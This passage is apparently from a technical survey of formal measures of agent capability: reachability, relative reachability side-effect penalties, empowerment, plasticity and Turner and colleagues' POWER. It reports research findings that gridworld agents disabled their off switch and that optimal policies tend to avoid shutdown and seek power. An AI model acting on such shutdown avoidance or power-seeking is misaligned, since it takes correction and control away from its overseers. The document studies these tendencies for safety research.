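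Linear behaviours are also unusually easy to recover from data. Sasfi, Padoan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control*, explain that over a long enough period the behaviour is a flat space with one dimension for each control at each step and one for each state variable. The cart's ten-step behaviour has twelve dimensions, ten for the pushes and two for the starting position and velocity. If the system is controllable, sufficiently varied recordings span the whole space, so an engineer can find every possible trajectory without knowing the equations. Sasfi and colleagues extend this to noisy systems by adding a random Gaussian deviation to each permitted trajectory. An engineer cannot tell from data how to divide a trajectory into these two parts, but can still determine the distribution of future outputs given the past and the planned controls.

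Unlike linear systems, nonlinear systems can permit two trajectories but not their average. Preciado (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems*, gives the example *x*′ = *x*² + *u*, where *x*′ is the next state and *u* is the control input. When *u* = 0, a system at 0 stays at 0 and a system at 1 stays at 1, but a system at ½ moves to ¼, so the average of the first two trajectories is not permitted. A coin toss between those two is still possible, so Preciado studies probability distributions over permitted trajectories. These distributions always form a convex set whose extreme points are single trajectories. For a deterministic system with a known start, they are exactly the capability set of an agent that can choose any controls and randomise among them.

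### Reaching a probability or a distribution

When a system is noisy, a controller may be able to make reaching a target likely but not certain. Vinod and Oishi (2018), in *Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, calculate the highest probability of keeping a system inside a target tube, which is a set of acceptable states for each time step. This probability is the optimal value for the goal of staying in the tube.

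In their simplest example, the state is a single number. At each of five steps the controller can change it by up to 0.1, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 then disturbs it. The tube narrows from ±1 at the start to about ±0.08 at the end. The calculation runs backwards:

1. At the final step, give each state inside the tube the value 1 and each state outside it the value 0.
2. One step earlier, give each state inside the tube the highest expected next value that any permitted control achieves. States outside get 0.
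3. Repeat until the first step. The value of each starting state is then the highest probability of staying in the tube from there.

For instance, a controller that is within 0.1 of the centre one step before the end can aim exactly at the centre, and will finish inside the tube about 98.6% of the time. The starting states whose value is at least 0.8 form the 0.8-level reach set.

A count of reachable states needs a threshold of this kind, and the choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two agents. If any positive probability is enough, or if the threshold is 0.8, the noisy agent can reach three outcomes and the precise agent two. At 0.9, the precise agent can still reach two, but the noisy agent can reach none.

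In covariance steering, the target is a distribution with a chosen mean and spread. Suppose the next state is *x* + *u* plus noise with variance 0.001, and *x* currently has mean zero and variance 0.04. If the controller observes *x* and sets *u* = −*x*/2, the next variance is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. Setting *u* = −*x* reduces it to 0.001. No policy can make the variance smaller, because the noise is added after the controller acts.

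A separate distribution for each time step doesn't capture how the steps are connected, and neither does an occupancy measure. Preciado constructs two distributions over trajectories that have the same distribution of states and controls at every step, but only one satisfies a requirement that links different times.

### Relative reachability

Reachability entered AI safety as a way to discourage side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase that stands in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed penalising an agent when it makes states of the world harder to reach. They define the reachability *R*(*s*; *y*) of state *y* from state *s* as the highest expected value of γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps taken to get there and γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching *y*.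 The penalty compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *b*:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ_y max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |*S*| states, with gains counted as zero. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets how much side effects matter.

Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted (inaction), and the state that would have resulted if it had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction). For stepwise inaction, they also compared what would happen later, to catch delayed effects. They tested the combinations in small gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table shows which baselines led to the desired behaviour with relative reachability.

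| Gridworld | Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | leave a person's food on a conveyor belt | no | yes | yes |
| Vase | take a vase off the belt and leave it off | yes | not if γ < 1 | yes |
| Box | push a box aside without trapping it in a corner | yes | yes | yes |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because a person eating it would be an irreversible change. With the inaction baseline and γ below 1, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back where it would break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In the Box world, a simpler penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline failed every time. Any push made an exact return impossible and brought the maximum penalty, so trapping the box added no further penalty.

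These are best-case results because, for each penalty and gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which was hidden from the agent. In another gridworld, agents using the inaction baseline disabled their off switch when the penalty covered only losses. Penalising gains as well prevented this but can also discourage useful changes. The exact method requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a gridworld.

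Relative reachability compares states one by one, so it can detect losses that a measure of size would miss. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi with a vase and have as much empowerment as before. Relative reachability also detects a loss when either of the two imaginary agents is changed into the other. If damage turned the precise agent into the noisy one, the reachability of A and B would each fall by 0.2, an average loss of about 0.13 over the three outcomes. The opposite change would reduce the reachability of C by 0.8, an average loss of about 0.27.

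But a penalty of zero does not guarantee inclusion. Suppose an agent also hits its target with probability 0.8, but always lands on B when it misses A, on C when it misses B, and on A when it misses C. It reaches every outcome exactly as well as the noisy agent, so the penalty is zero in both directions. Yet by aiming at A it can rule out C, which the noisy agent can't do.

In 2019 Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised the measure to attainable utility, which replaces the list of states with a set of reward functions and penalises changes in the agent's optimal value for each function. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents using either measure with the stepwise baseline avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour. Attainable utility can capture more than which states the agent can reach, but the designer has to choose the reward functions.

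Relative reachability involves a similar choice, because the average depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose an intact vase can stand in any of nine places and a broken vase counts as one state. With γ = 1, breaking the vase makes nine of the ten states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.9. If the description leaves out the vase's position, there are only two states and the penalty is 0.5. If the intact vase counts as one state but the description distinguishes nine arrangements of the shards, all within the agent's reach, the penalty is 0.1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people care much more about some states than others.

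## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can determine

Empowerment measures any agent's influence in bits, so it can compare a cart with a heater, which the area of a reachable set can't do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as an alternative to designing a new utility function for every case. They define it as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's "actuation channel", the most information the agent's actions could carry to its own later sensor readings. If nothing an agent does affects what it later senses, its empowerment is zero.

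The measure assumes that options are worth having even before anyone knows what they are for. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early research, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

### Information and capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty with entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits. It is zero when the outcome is certain.

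The mutual information between an action *X* and a later sensor state *Y* is the amount by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the state before we know the action, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average entropy that remains afterwards.

If the precise agent tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the choice removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the noisy agent picks one of its three targets at random, the outcome has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Knowing the target still leaves 0.92 bits, because the agent misses one time in five, so the mutual information is about 0.66 bits.

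Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of probabilities for the inputs can produce. Claude Shannon used it to measure how much information a noisy line can reliably transmit. Empowerment is the capacity of a channel whose inputs are actions and whose outputs are later sensor states:

empowerment = max over *p*(*x*) of *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Neither imaginary agent can improve on the figures above by choosing its actions in different proportions, so the precise agent's empowerment is 1 bit and the noisy agent's is 0.66 bits. This reverses the ranking by area, in which the precise agent scored zero. But a noisy agent that hit its target more than about 89.6% of the time would have more empowerment than the precise agent. The steadier version of the noisy agent, which hits its target 90% of the time, has 1.02 bits.

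Empowerment also depends on where the misses go. Relative reachability could not distinguish the noisy agent from the one whose misses follow a fixed pattern. The second agent has more empowerment, 0.86 bits, because each outcome could have come from only two targets.

### Why the definition takes a maximum

The mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes depends on how often the agent takes each action. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 leave a door shut and one opens it. If it picks an action uniformly at random, the door stays shut 99% of the time, and the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. Yet the agent can decide whether the door opens, which is a full bit of control. The maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing actions is also one bit, reached when the agent opens the door half the time. Adding 900 more actions that leave the door shut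 would reduce the mutual information under random choice but not the maximum.

The action probabilities that produce the maximum are used only to measure empowerment. An agent that seeks high empowerment does not normally choose its actions with those probabilities.

The calculation must also separate influence from correlation. If a man takes an umbrella whenever the forecast predicts rain, his choice carries information about the afternoon's weather but does not affect it. Salge and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that would result from setting the action directly, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it.

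### Calculating empowerment

In a deterministic world, the action determines the resulting sensor state, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. *n*-step empowerment treats each sequence of *n* actions as one action and uses the sensor state at the end. The first demonstration, in 2005, used a maze of 10 by 10 cells in which an agent could step in four directions or stay put. Its 5-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to 46 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covered only five steps.

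When the world is noisy, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), which measures how far a distribution *p* is from another distribution *q*. The divergence is zero if the two are the same and infinite if *p* can produce something that *q* rules out. It is not an ordinary distance, because swapping *p* and *q* usually changes it. The algorithm has five steps:

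1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Average the actions' outcome distributions, using those probabilities as weights.
3. For each action, calculate the divergence *d* of its outcome distribution from the average.
4. Multiply the action's probability by 2 to the power *d*, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weighted average of the divergences stops rising. That average is the empowerment.

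In the door example, the divergence is 0.0145 bits for each of the 99 useless actions and 6.64 bits for the useful one. Step 4 multiplies their probabilities by about 1.01 and 100, respectively. After rescaling, the useful action has a probability of exactly one half, so one round is enough. Noisy channels usually need more rounds, and each round takes more computation when plans are long, because five available actions give 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million sequences of ten.

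Continuous quantities bring another difficulty. Without noise, an agent could encode an unlimited number of digits in the position of a cart, and its empowerment would be infinite. Salge and colleagues assume Gaussian noise and limit the average squared effort to a budget *P*. If the system is linear and the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues λᵢ of the controllability Gramian determine the answer:

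empowerment = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + λᵢ*P*ᵢ), where the *P*ᵢ add up to *P*

Each eigenvalue measures how strongly effort affects the final state in one direction, and *P*ᵢ is the effort spent on that direction. The best way to divide the budget, called water-filling, is to spend effort on the strongest direction first, and on a weaker one only when more effort on the stronger ones would add less information.

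The two-step cart's Gramian has eigenvalues of about 2.62 and 0.38. With a budget of 1, all the effort goes to the stronger direction and the empowerment is 0.93 bits. The weaker direction receives effort only when the budget exceeds about 2.24. With a budget of 10, both directions receive effort and the empowerment is 2.70 bits. Recording velocity in different units rescales the noise along with the signal, so the empowerment doesn't change.

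The size of the budget can change which states have the highest empowerment. In simulations that Salge and colleagues describe, a motor-driven pendulum always moved towards the next state with the highest empowerment. It typically swung up and balanced upright. With a larger budget it could remain hanging at the bottom, because both the stronger and the weaker direction then contributed to its empowerment.

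### The radius of a capability set

Empowerment also has a geometric description that does not mention actions. The ball with centre *q* and radius *r* is the set of distributions whose divergence from *q* is at most *r*. Channel capacity equals the radius of the smallest ball that contains every distribution the agent can bring about.

1. The radius is at least the capacity. Give each action some probability, and let *m* be the resulting average of the outcome distributions. The mutual information is the average divergence of those distributions from *m*. Measuring from another centre *q* increases this average by exactly *D*(*m*‖*q*), which is never negative. So the average divergence from any centre is at least the mutual information, and the largest divergence is at least the average. This is true for all action probabilities, including those that achieve the capacity.
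2. The radius is at most the capacity. Choose the action probabilities that achieve the capacity, *C*. If some action's distribution had a divergence from *m* greater than *C*, shifting a little probability to that action would increase the mutual information, which is impossible at a maximum. So the ball with centre *m* and radius *C* contains every action's distribution.

These balls are convex, so a ball that contains an agent's basic options also contains all their mixtures. Empowerment therefore depends only on the convex set of achievable distributions, not on how many actions the agent has or what they are. Empowerment never falls when this set grows, because any ball that contains the larger set also contains the smaller one.

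The smallest ball around the precise agent's segment is centred at (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the one around the noisy agent's triangle is centred at the triangle's middle. An agent with all the abilities of both would have an empowerment of 1.29 bits. It would reach this maximum by choosing A and B about 39% of the time each and aiming at C, where it can miss, about 23% of the time.

However, empowerment can stay the same when the set grows, even if the agent gains the power to prevent an outcome. Suppose the noisy agent learns to rule out C by bringing about A and B with probability one half each. This distribution is inside the old ball, 0.58 bits from its centre, so the agent's empowerment remains 0.66. But if C is worth −1 and the other outcomes are worth 0, the agent's optimal value rises from −0.1 to 0.

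Nor does higher empowerment imply inclusion, since the precise agent has more empowerment than the noisy one but cannot bring about C.

The same geometry affects skill learning, in which an agent with no reward trains policies, called skills, so that the skill it is using can be identified from the states it visits. If training perfectly maximises the mutual information between skills and states, every skill in use lies on the surface of the smallest ball, at a corner of the set of achievable distributions. The agent learns no skills at corners inside the ball. The noisy agent's new way to rule out C is at one of these corners, so a perfect skill learner would not learn it, even though it is the best policy when the goal is to avoid C. Benjamin Eysenbach, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine showed in 2021 that skill learning of this kind does not, in general, find an optimal policy for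 every reward.

### Fixed plans and policies that respond

The radius theorem applies to Fox's capability set if the channel's inputs are all the agent's policies and its outputs are whole trajectories. Most calculations of empowerment use narrower inputs and outputs.

Empowerment is usually calculated open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. A closed-loop policy can respond to what the agent observes. For example, suppose a light turns red or green at random, and the agent then presses a red or a green button. Its final sensor reading shows only whether the colours match. Any fixed plan produces a match half the time, so open-loop empowerment is zero. An agent that looks at the light first can guarantee a match or a mismatch, which gives it 1 bit. Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because a fixed plan is a policy that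 ignores what the agent sees. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most scenarios, though they mention an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback increases empowerment.

Most calculations also consider only the final sensor state. If two corridors lead to the same room, an agent's choice between them adds nothing to empowerment calculated this way, although the trajectories differ.

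### Experiments with agents that seek empowerment

Researchers have mostly used empowerment to motivate artificial agents, which move at each step to the next state with the highest empowerment. They hope that such states are useful for many tasks. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates this with a simulated taxi that has a 20% chance of moving at random on a grid of 25 squares. Its 3-step empowerment varied between about 2.2 and 4.0 bits. It was generally higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners, but it also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, near the destination, because the taxi could do something there that it could not do elsewhere. These places were also the subgoals of the taxi's usual task, although the calculation used no reward.

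Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let agents rebuild a small three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The standard agent had 12 actions, including moving, taking a block and placing one. This gives about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, far too many to check. So for each state it could move to next, the agent simulated 1,000 random sequences in an exact model of the world and counted the different positions where they ended.

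Agents with the same controller but different bodies changed their surroundings in different ways. Those that could climb one block usually dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. Those that could fly cleared blocks out of their way. Those that could do neither usually stayed where they were because they could not have climbed out of a hole, though their estimates still counted the positions they could reach by digging.

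In another test, lava spread from one corner and killed any agent next to it. No agent died in about 50 runs. Some made an island, others dug a covered network of tunnels, and others stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. They had no instruction to stay alive, but a dead agent can't move, so its empowerment is zero. The worlds were tiny and deterministic, and the agents could predict them perfectly. Random sampling can also miss rare possibilities. If one sequence in 1,000 leads to some position, 1,000 samples find it only about 63% of the time.

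*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested a learner that did not know its world in advance. In three gridworlds, it received a reward only for completing a task, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The learner trained two predictors of its next sensor state, only one of which received its latest action as an input. The more that knowing the action improved the prediction, the larger the bonus the learner earned. The paper compared it with a learner that had no bonus and a "curious" one that earned a bonus for unfamiliar states. The table gives the average number of time steps, over ten runs, before each learner first succeeded consistently. A run without success counted as ten million steps.

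| Task | No bonus | Curiosity bonus | Empowerment-inspired bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Unlock a door and reach a goal | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Fetch a key and use it to reach a ball | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

Compared with no bonus, the empowerment-inspired bonus helped greatly in the first task, made no significant difference in the second and helped a little in the third. The bonus depends on how the learner currently behaves, whereas empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, and the bonus is related to a lower bound on empowerment only under several assumptions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewarding influence can aid exploration than that rewarding empowerment itself can.

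### Several agents

One agent's actions can reduce another's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear-Gaussian calculation to groups by treating the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. The agents take turns dividing their effort by water-filling until none can increase its empowerment by changing its own division while the others keep theirs.

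Their first simulation has two motor-driven pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent senses only its own angle. When both agents sought their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to hold itself upright and restrain the other through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both stand upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated its partner. When one agent instead sought to increase its partner's empowerment, the partner could stand upright even if its motor was too weak to do so alone.

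The second simulation had 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. With no other motive, they soon all moved the same way, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent could also steer to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. Shah and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model in which agents kept as many future views open as possible and formed a single aligned flock. They say such differences matter partly because of what the agents sense.

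### Plasticity

The environment also influences the agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as the degree to which its observations influence its actions. The agent's observations are the environment's outputs, and its actions are the environment's inputs. They prove that the agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

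On the podcast TalkRL, David Abel gives the example of two musicians, Alice and Bob. If Alice only repeats what Bob plays, she is highly plastic and he is highly empowered. Abel also explains that the definitions leave out reward so that agent and environment can swap roles.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. But having too little plasticity can also reduce an agent's control. In the example with the light and the buttons, an agent that ignored the light would lose all control over whether the colours match. They suggest, speculatively, that a system is an agent exactly when both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. By this definition, a thermostat that controls a heater could be an agent, but a thermometer could not, because its reading has no effect on the temperature.

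### Sensors, horizons and noise

The formula for empowerment is the same for every agent, but the result depends on what the agent senses, the time horizon and the assumed amount of noise. Changing the sensor can reverse the ranking of two agents. If the sensor detects only whether C happened, the precise agent's empowerment falls from 1 bit to zero, while the noisy agent still has 0.40 bits.

This dependence is partly deliberate. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, intended the measure to reflect an agent's body only as far as the agent can observe its effects. In their early experiments with a box on a grid, an agent that could push the box and sense its position had more empowerment near the box. An agent that could push the box but not sense it had the same empowerment everywhere. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's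 way, whether or not the agent could sense it.

Looking further ahead can make empowerment less useful. In a connected maze with 100 cells, an agent with enough steps can reach every cell from anywhere, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits in every cell and gives it no reason to prefer one to another. Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the agent's sensor records every past action, because each action sequence then ends in a different sensor state. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation stands out for them.

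One reply is to fix the conventions before making comparisons. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring empowerment per joule of energy. They ask researchers to state the horizon, the resolution or noise model, and whether the output is the agent's observation or the full state of the environment. They accept that the numbers are relative to a benchmark. Shared conventions make a comparison repeatable, but someone still has to choose them, and that choice can decide the result, as in the example of the precise and noisy agents.

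### Objective, subjective and true empowerment

Objective empowerment is what an outside observer would calculate from the actual state of the world and the actual effects of the agent's actions. Subjective empowerment is what the agent would calculate from its own information and its own model. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. If the agent knows where it is, it can predict four different results, so its subjective empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict its next position whatever it does, so its subjective empowerment is zero.

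With a correct model, better information about the current state can only raise the average, so subjective empowerment cannot exceed the objective figure. A mistaken model can make the subjective figure too low or too high. A prisoner who does not know that the door is unlocked underestimates their options, and an operator who trusts a disconnected lever overestimates them. An agent that seeks subjective empowerment may also mistake its own ignorance for noise. It may avoid an unfamiliar place because it cannot predict what its actions would do there, although exploring might reveal that it has a great deal of control.

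In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) use a subjective version of empowerment as a measure of agency. They calculate the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the observations it anticipates in a simple maze, and change the agent's internal model to produce zero, intermediate and high agency. This version suits questions about how an agent represents its own influence, but measuring what the agent could actually bring about requires the objective version.

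Massari and colleagues use "true" empowerment to mean the exact channel capacity, as opposed to the approximations that large problems require. An estimate can therefore be objective without being true in this sense. For instance, the block-world agents used an exact model of their world but sampled only 1,000 sequences.

### Controllable trivia

Empowerment depends on how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of how much they matter. Someone who controls 20 independent light switches has 20 bits of empowerment, while someone who can only decide whether to shut down a failing nuclear reactor has 1 bit.

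A designer can reduce this problem by restricting the sensor to things that matter, as Salge and colleagues did when they counted only the agents' positions in the block world. But the designer must then judge what is valuable, and the measure was supposed to make that unnecessary. Measuring goal attainment requires a similar judgment, which is explicit in the choice of which goals count.

Another reply is that empowerment was only meant to guide agents with nothing more specific to pursue, as the title *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* implies. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent that only maximises empowerment will not seek out the state a designer wants if that state is not highly empowered.

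## POWER: optimal value averaged over many rewards

A single reward can favour either of the imaginary agents, so one remedy is to average over many. Legg and Hutter proposed an average of this kind as a definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, and add up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

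V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that the agent's policy π earns in environment μ, where the total reward is at most 1. Each environment includes its own reward rule, so the sum covers different goals as well as different surroundings. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments.

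These weights favour agents that expect simple patterns. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 predict 10, although a more complicated formula fits these numbers and continues with 58. Deep Blue, the chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher.

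Universal intelligence measures what an agent does, not what it could do. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024.

### The definition of POWER

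Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, keep the environment fixed and vary only the reward. They take the agent's optimal value for each reward function and average it over a distribution *D* of reward functions. For an agent in state *s* with discount factor γ, the definition is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)] over reward functions *R* drawn from *D*

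*V*\*(*s*, γ) is the optimal value for *R*, starting from *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front divides the result by the total weight of later steps, γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. This gives an average reward per step, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

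In one of the paper's small decision graphs, an agent at a junction can shut down permanently, go left into one room or go right into another. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left-hand room it can stay in only one of the two, and must return there after each visit to the other. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

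- After shutdown, the agent gets the same state forever, whatever its reward. POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw.
- In the right-hand room, the agent can pick the better state and stay there. POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.
- In the left-hand room, starting from the state where it can stay, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, because the agent can enjoy the other state only every second step.

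Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits such problems better than empowerment because empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon. They compare two environments in which an agent passes through an intermediate state and then reaches a final one. The agent can choose the two states independently only in the second environment. Empowerment calculated from the state at a fixed step is the same in both, but POWER is generally higher in the second. They accept that calculating empowerment over whole trajectories might remove this difference between the measures.

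Because POWER uses optimal values, it counts policies that the agent could never find. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet few people would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows for each reward. Their example has five possible final states, two of which require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that can find only the other three states scores 3/4, and one with full knowledge scores 5/6.

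### Scoring the precise agent and the noisy agent

If each outcome lasts forever once it happens, the normalisation cancels and POWER is the average optimal value. Let the rewards for A, B and C be independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The precise agent gets the larger of two draws, so its POWER is 2/3, or about 0.667. For the noisy agent, the three rewards add up to 1.5 on average and the largest averages 0.75, so its POWER is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. An agent with no influence would have a POWER of 0.5, and one that could make any outcome certain would have 0.75.

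The noisy agent scores slightly higher, although the precise agent has more empowerment. Now suppose the reward is 1 for either A or B, chosen with equal probability, and 0 for everything else. The precise agent scores 1 and the noisy agent 0.8, which reverses the ranking again.

Leaving out C might look like rigging the contest, but distributions that treat all three outcomes alike can disagree too:

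| Rewards | Precise agent | Noisy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform draws for A, B and C | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| 1 for A or B, with equal chance | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 for A, B or C, with equal chance | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| −1 for A, B or C, with equal chance | 0 | −0.1 |

The agents are the same in every row, so the distribution over rewards determines the ranking. Turner and colleagues recognise this dependence, pointing out that if the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

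An average can also favour an agent that has the lower optimal value under most reward functions. With uniform rewards, the precise agent has the higher optimal value about 70% of the time: whenever C is not the best outcome, and sometimes when C is only slightly better than the alternatives. But its average lead in those cases is about 0.07, while the noisy agent leads by about 0.20 in the rest, so the noisy agent has the higher average overall.

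### A geometric reading: half the mean width

For some distributions over rewards, POWER becomes a familiar measure of size. The following derivation, which Turner and colleagues do not claim, starts from Rosas's account of optimal values as half-spaces that enclose the capability set.

1. Treat a utility function *u* as an arrow of length 1. The optimal value *V*(*u*) measures how far the capability set extends in the direction of the arrow, and *V*(−*u*) measures how far it extends the opposite way. Their sum is the set's width in that direction, the distance between two parallel boundaries that just enclose it.
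2. Draw *u* evenly from all directions. Then *u* and −*u* are equally likely, so *V*(*u*) and *V*(−*u*) have the same average. Each average must be half the average width.

With three outcomes, adding the same amount to every utility adds that amount to both agents' scores, so only directions within the plane of the triangle matter. In a plane, the mean width of a convex set is its perimeter divided by π, where the perimeter of a line segment is twice its length. If the sides of the large triangle have length 1, the precise agent's set has perimeter 2 and the noisy agent's has perimeter 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, which is 5% larger. Under uniform rewards, an agent with no influence scores 0.5. The noisy agent scores 0.175 more than that and the precise agent 0.167 more, so the noisy agent's gain is also 5% larger.

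On this measure, the noisy agent would tie with the precise agent if it hit its target 7 times in 9, or about 77.8% of the time. With empowerment, they would tie at about 89.6%. At any hit rate in between, including the noisy agent's 80%, the noisy agent ranks higher on this measure and lower on empowerment.

A line segment has positive mean width but zero area. Mean width also always rises when a closed convex set grows, whereas empowerment does not. For instance, if the noisy agent gains the option (0.5, 0.5, 0), its mean width rises by about 1%.

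In longer processes, Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states, so the set to measure contains the agent's possible state occupancies rather than its distributions over whole trajectories. Drawing rewards evenly from all directions is also a choice, and the results depend on how finely the outcomes are described.

### What optimal policies tend to do

Since POWER depends on the distribution, Turner and colleagues looked for statements that hold under most distributions. They take a reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, and all the resulting reward functions form its orbit. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many reward functions as the reverse comparison does. They define "most" distributions over reward functions in the same way.

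Suppose one state in the decision graph is worth 1 and the other seven are worth 0. The orbit has eight members, one for each place the reward could be. An agent maximizing its long-run average reward should shut down if the reward is in the shutdown state, go left if it is in one of the two inner states on the left, and go right if it is in one of the two on the right. In the remaining three cases, the reward is at the junction or an entrance, where the agent can't stay, so every plan has a long-run average of zero. Shutdown is therefore the only best choice in one case, and the agent must avoid it to do best in four.

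The main theorem generalises this count. It concerns long-run behaviours, meaning the proportions of time that an agent eventually spends in each state. Let *X* and *Y* be two sets of long-run behaviours that the agent can choose. The theorem has two conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping certain pairs of states turns every behaviour in *Y* into one in *X*, so that *X* contains a copy of *Y*.
- Separation: the behaviours in *X* and *Y* share no states with any other behaviour that could be the unique best one for some reward.

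Then at least as many members of every orbit favour *X* as favour *Y*. Swapping the rewards of the paired states turns any reward function that favours *Y* into one that favours *X*, because the agent can now earn in *X* whatever it could previously earn in *Y*. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so those that favour *Y* can't outnumber those that favour *X*. If *X* also contains a behaviour outside the copy that could be uniquely best, then strictly more members favour *X* than *Y* in at least some orbits.

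A shutdown state offers only one long-run behaviour. If the agent could instead stay in either of two other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, with the usual score removed. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while an agent that stays alive can still reach thousands of others.

Similar results hold for agents that discount the future, but they require a stricter symmetry. All the futures available after one action, including the steps along the way, must have copies among the futures available after the other. Everyday environments rarely meet this condition.

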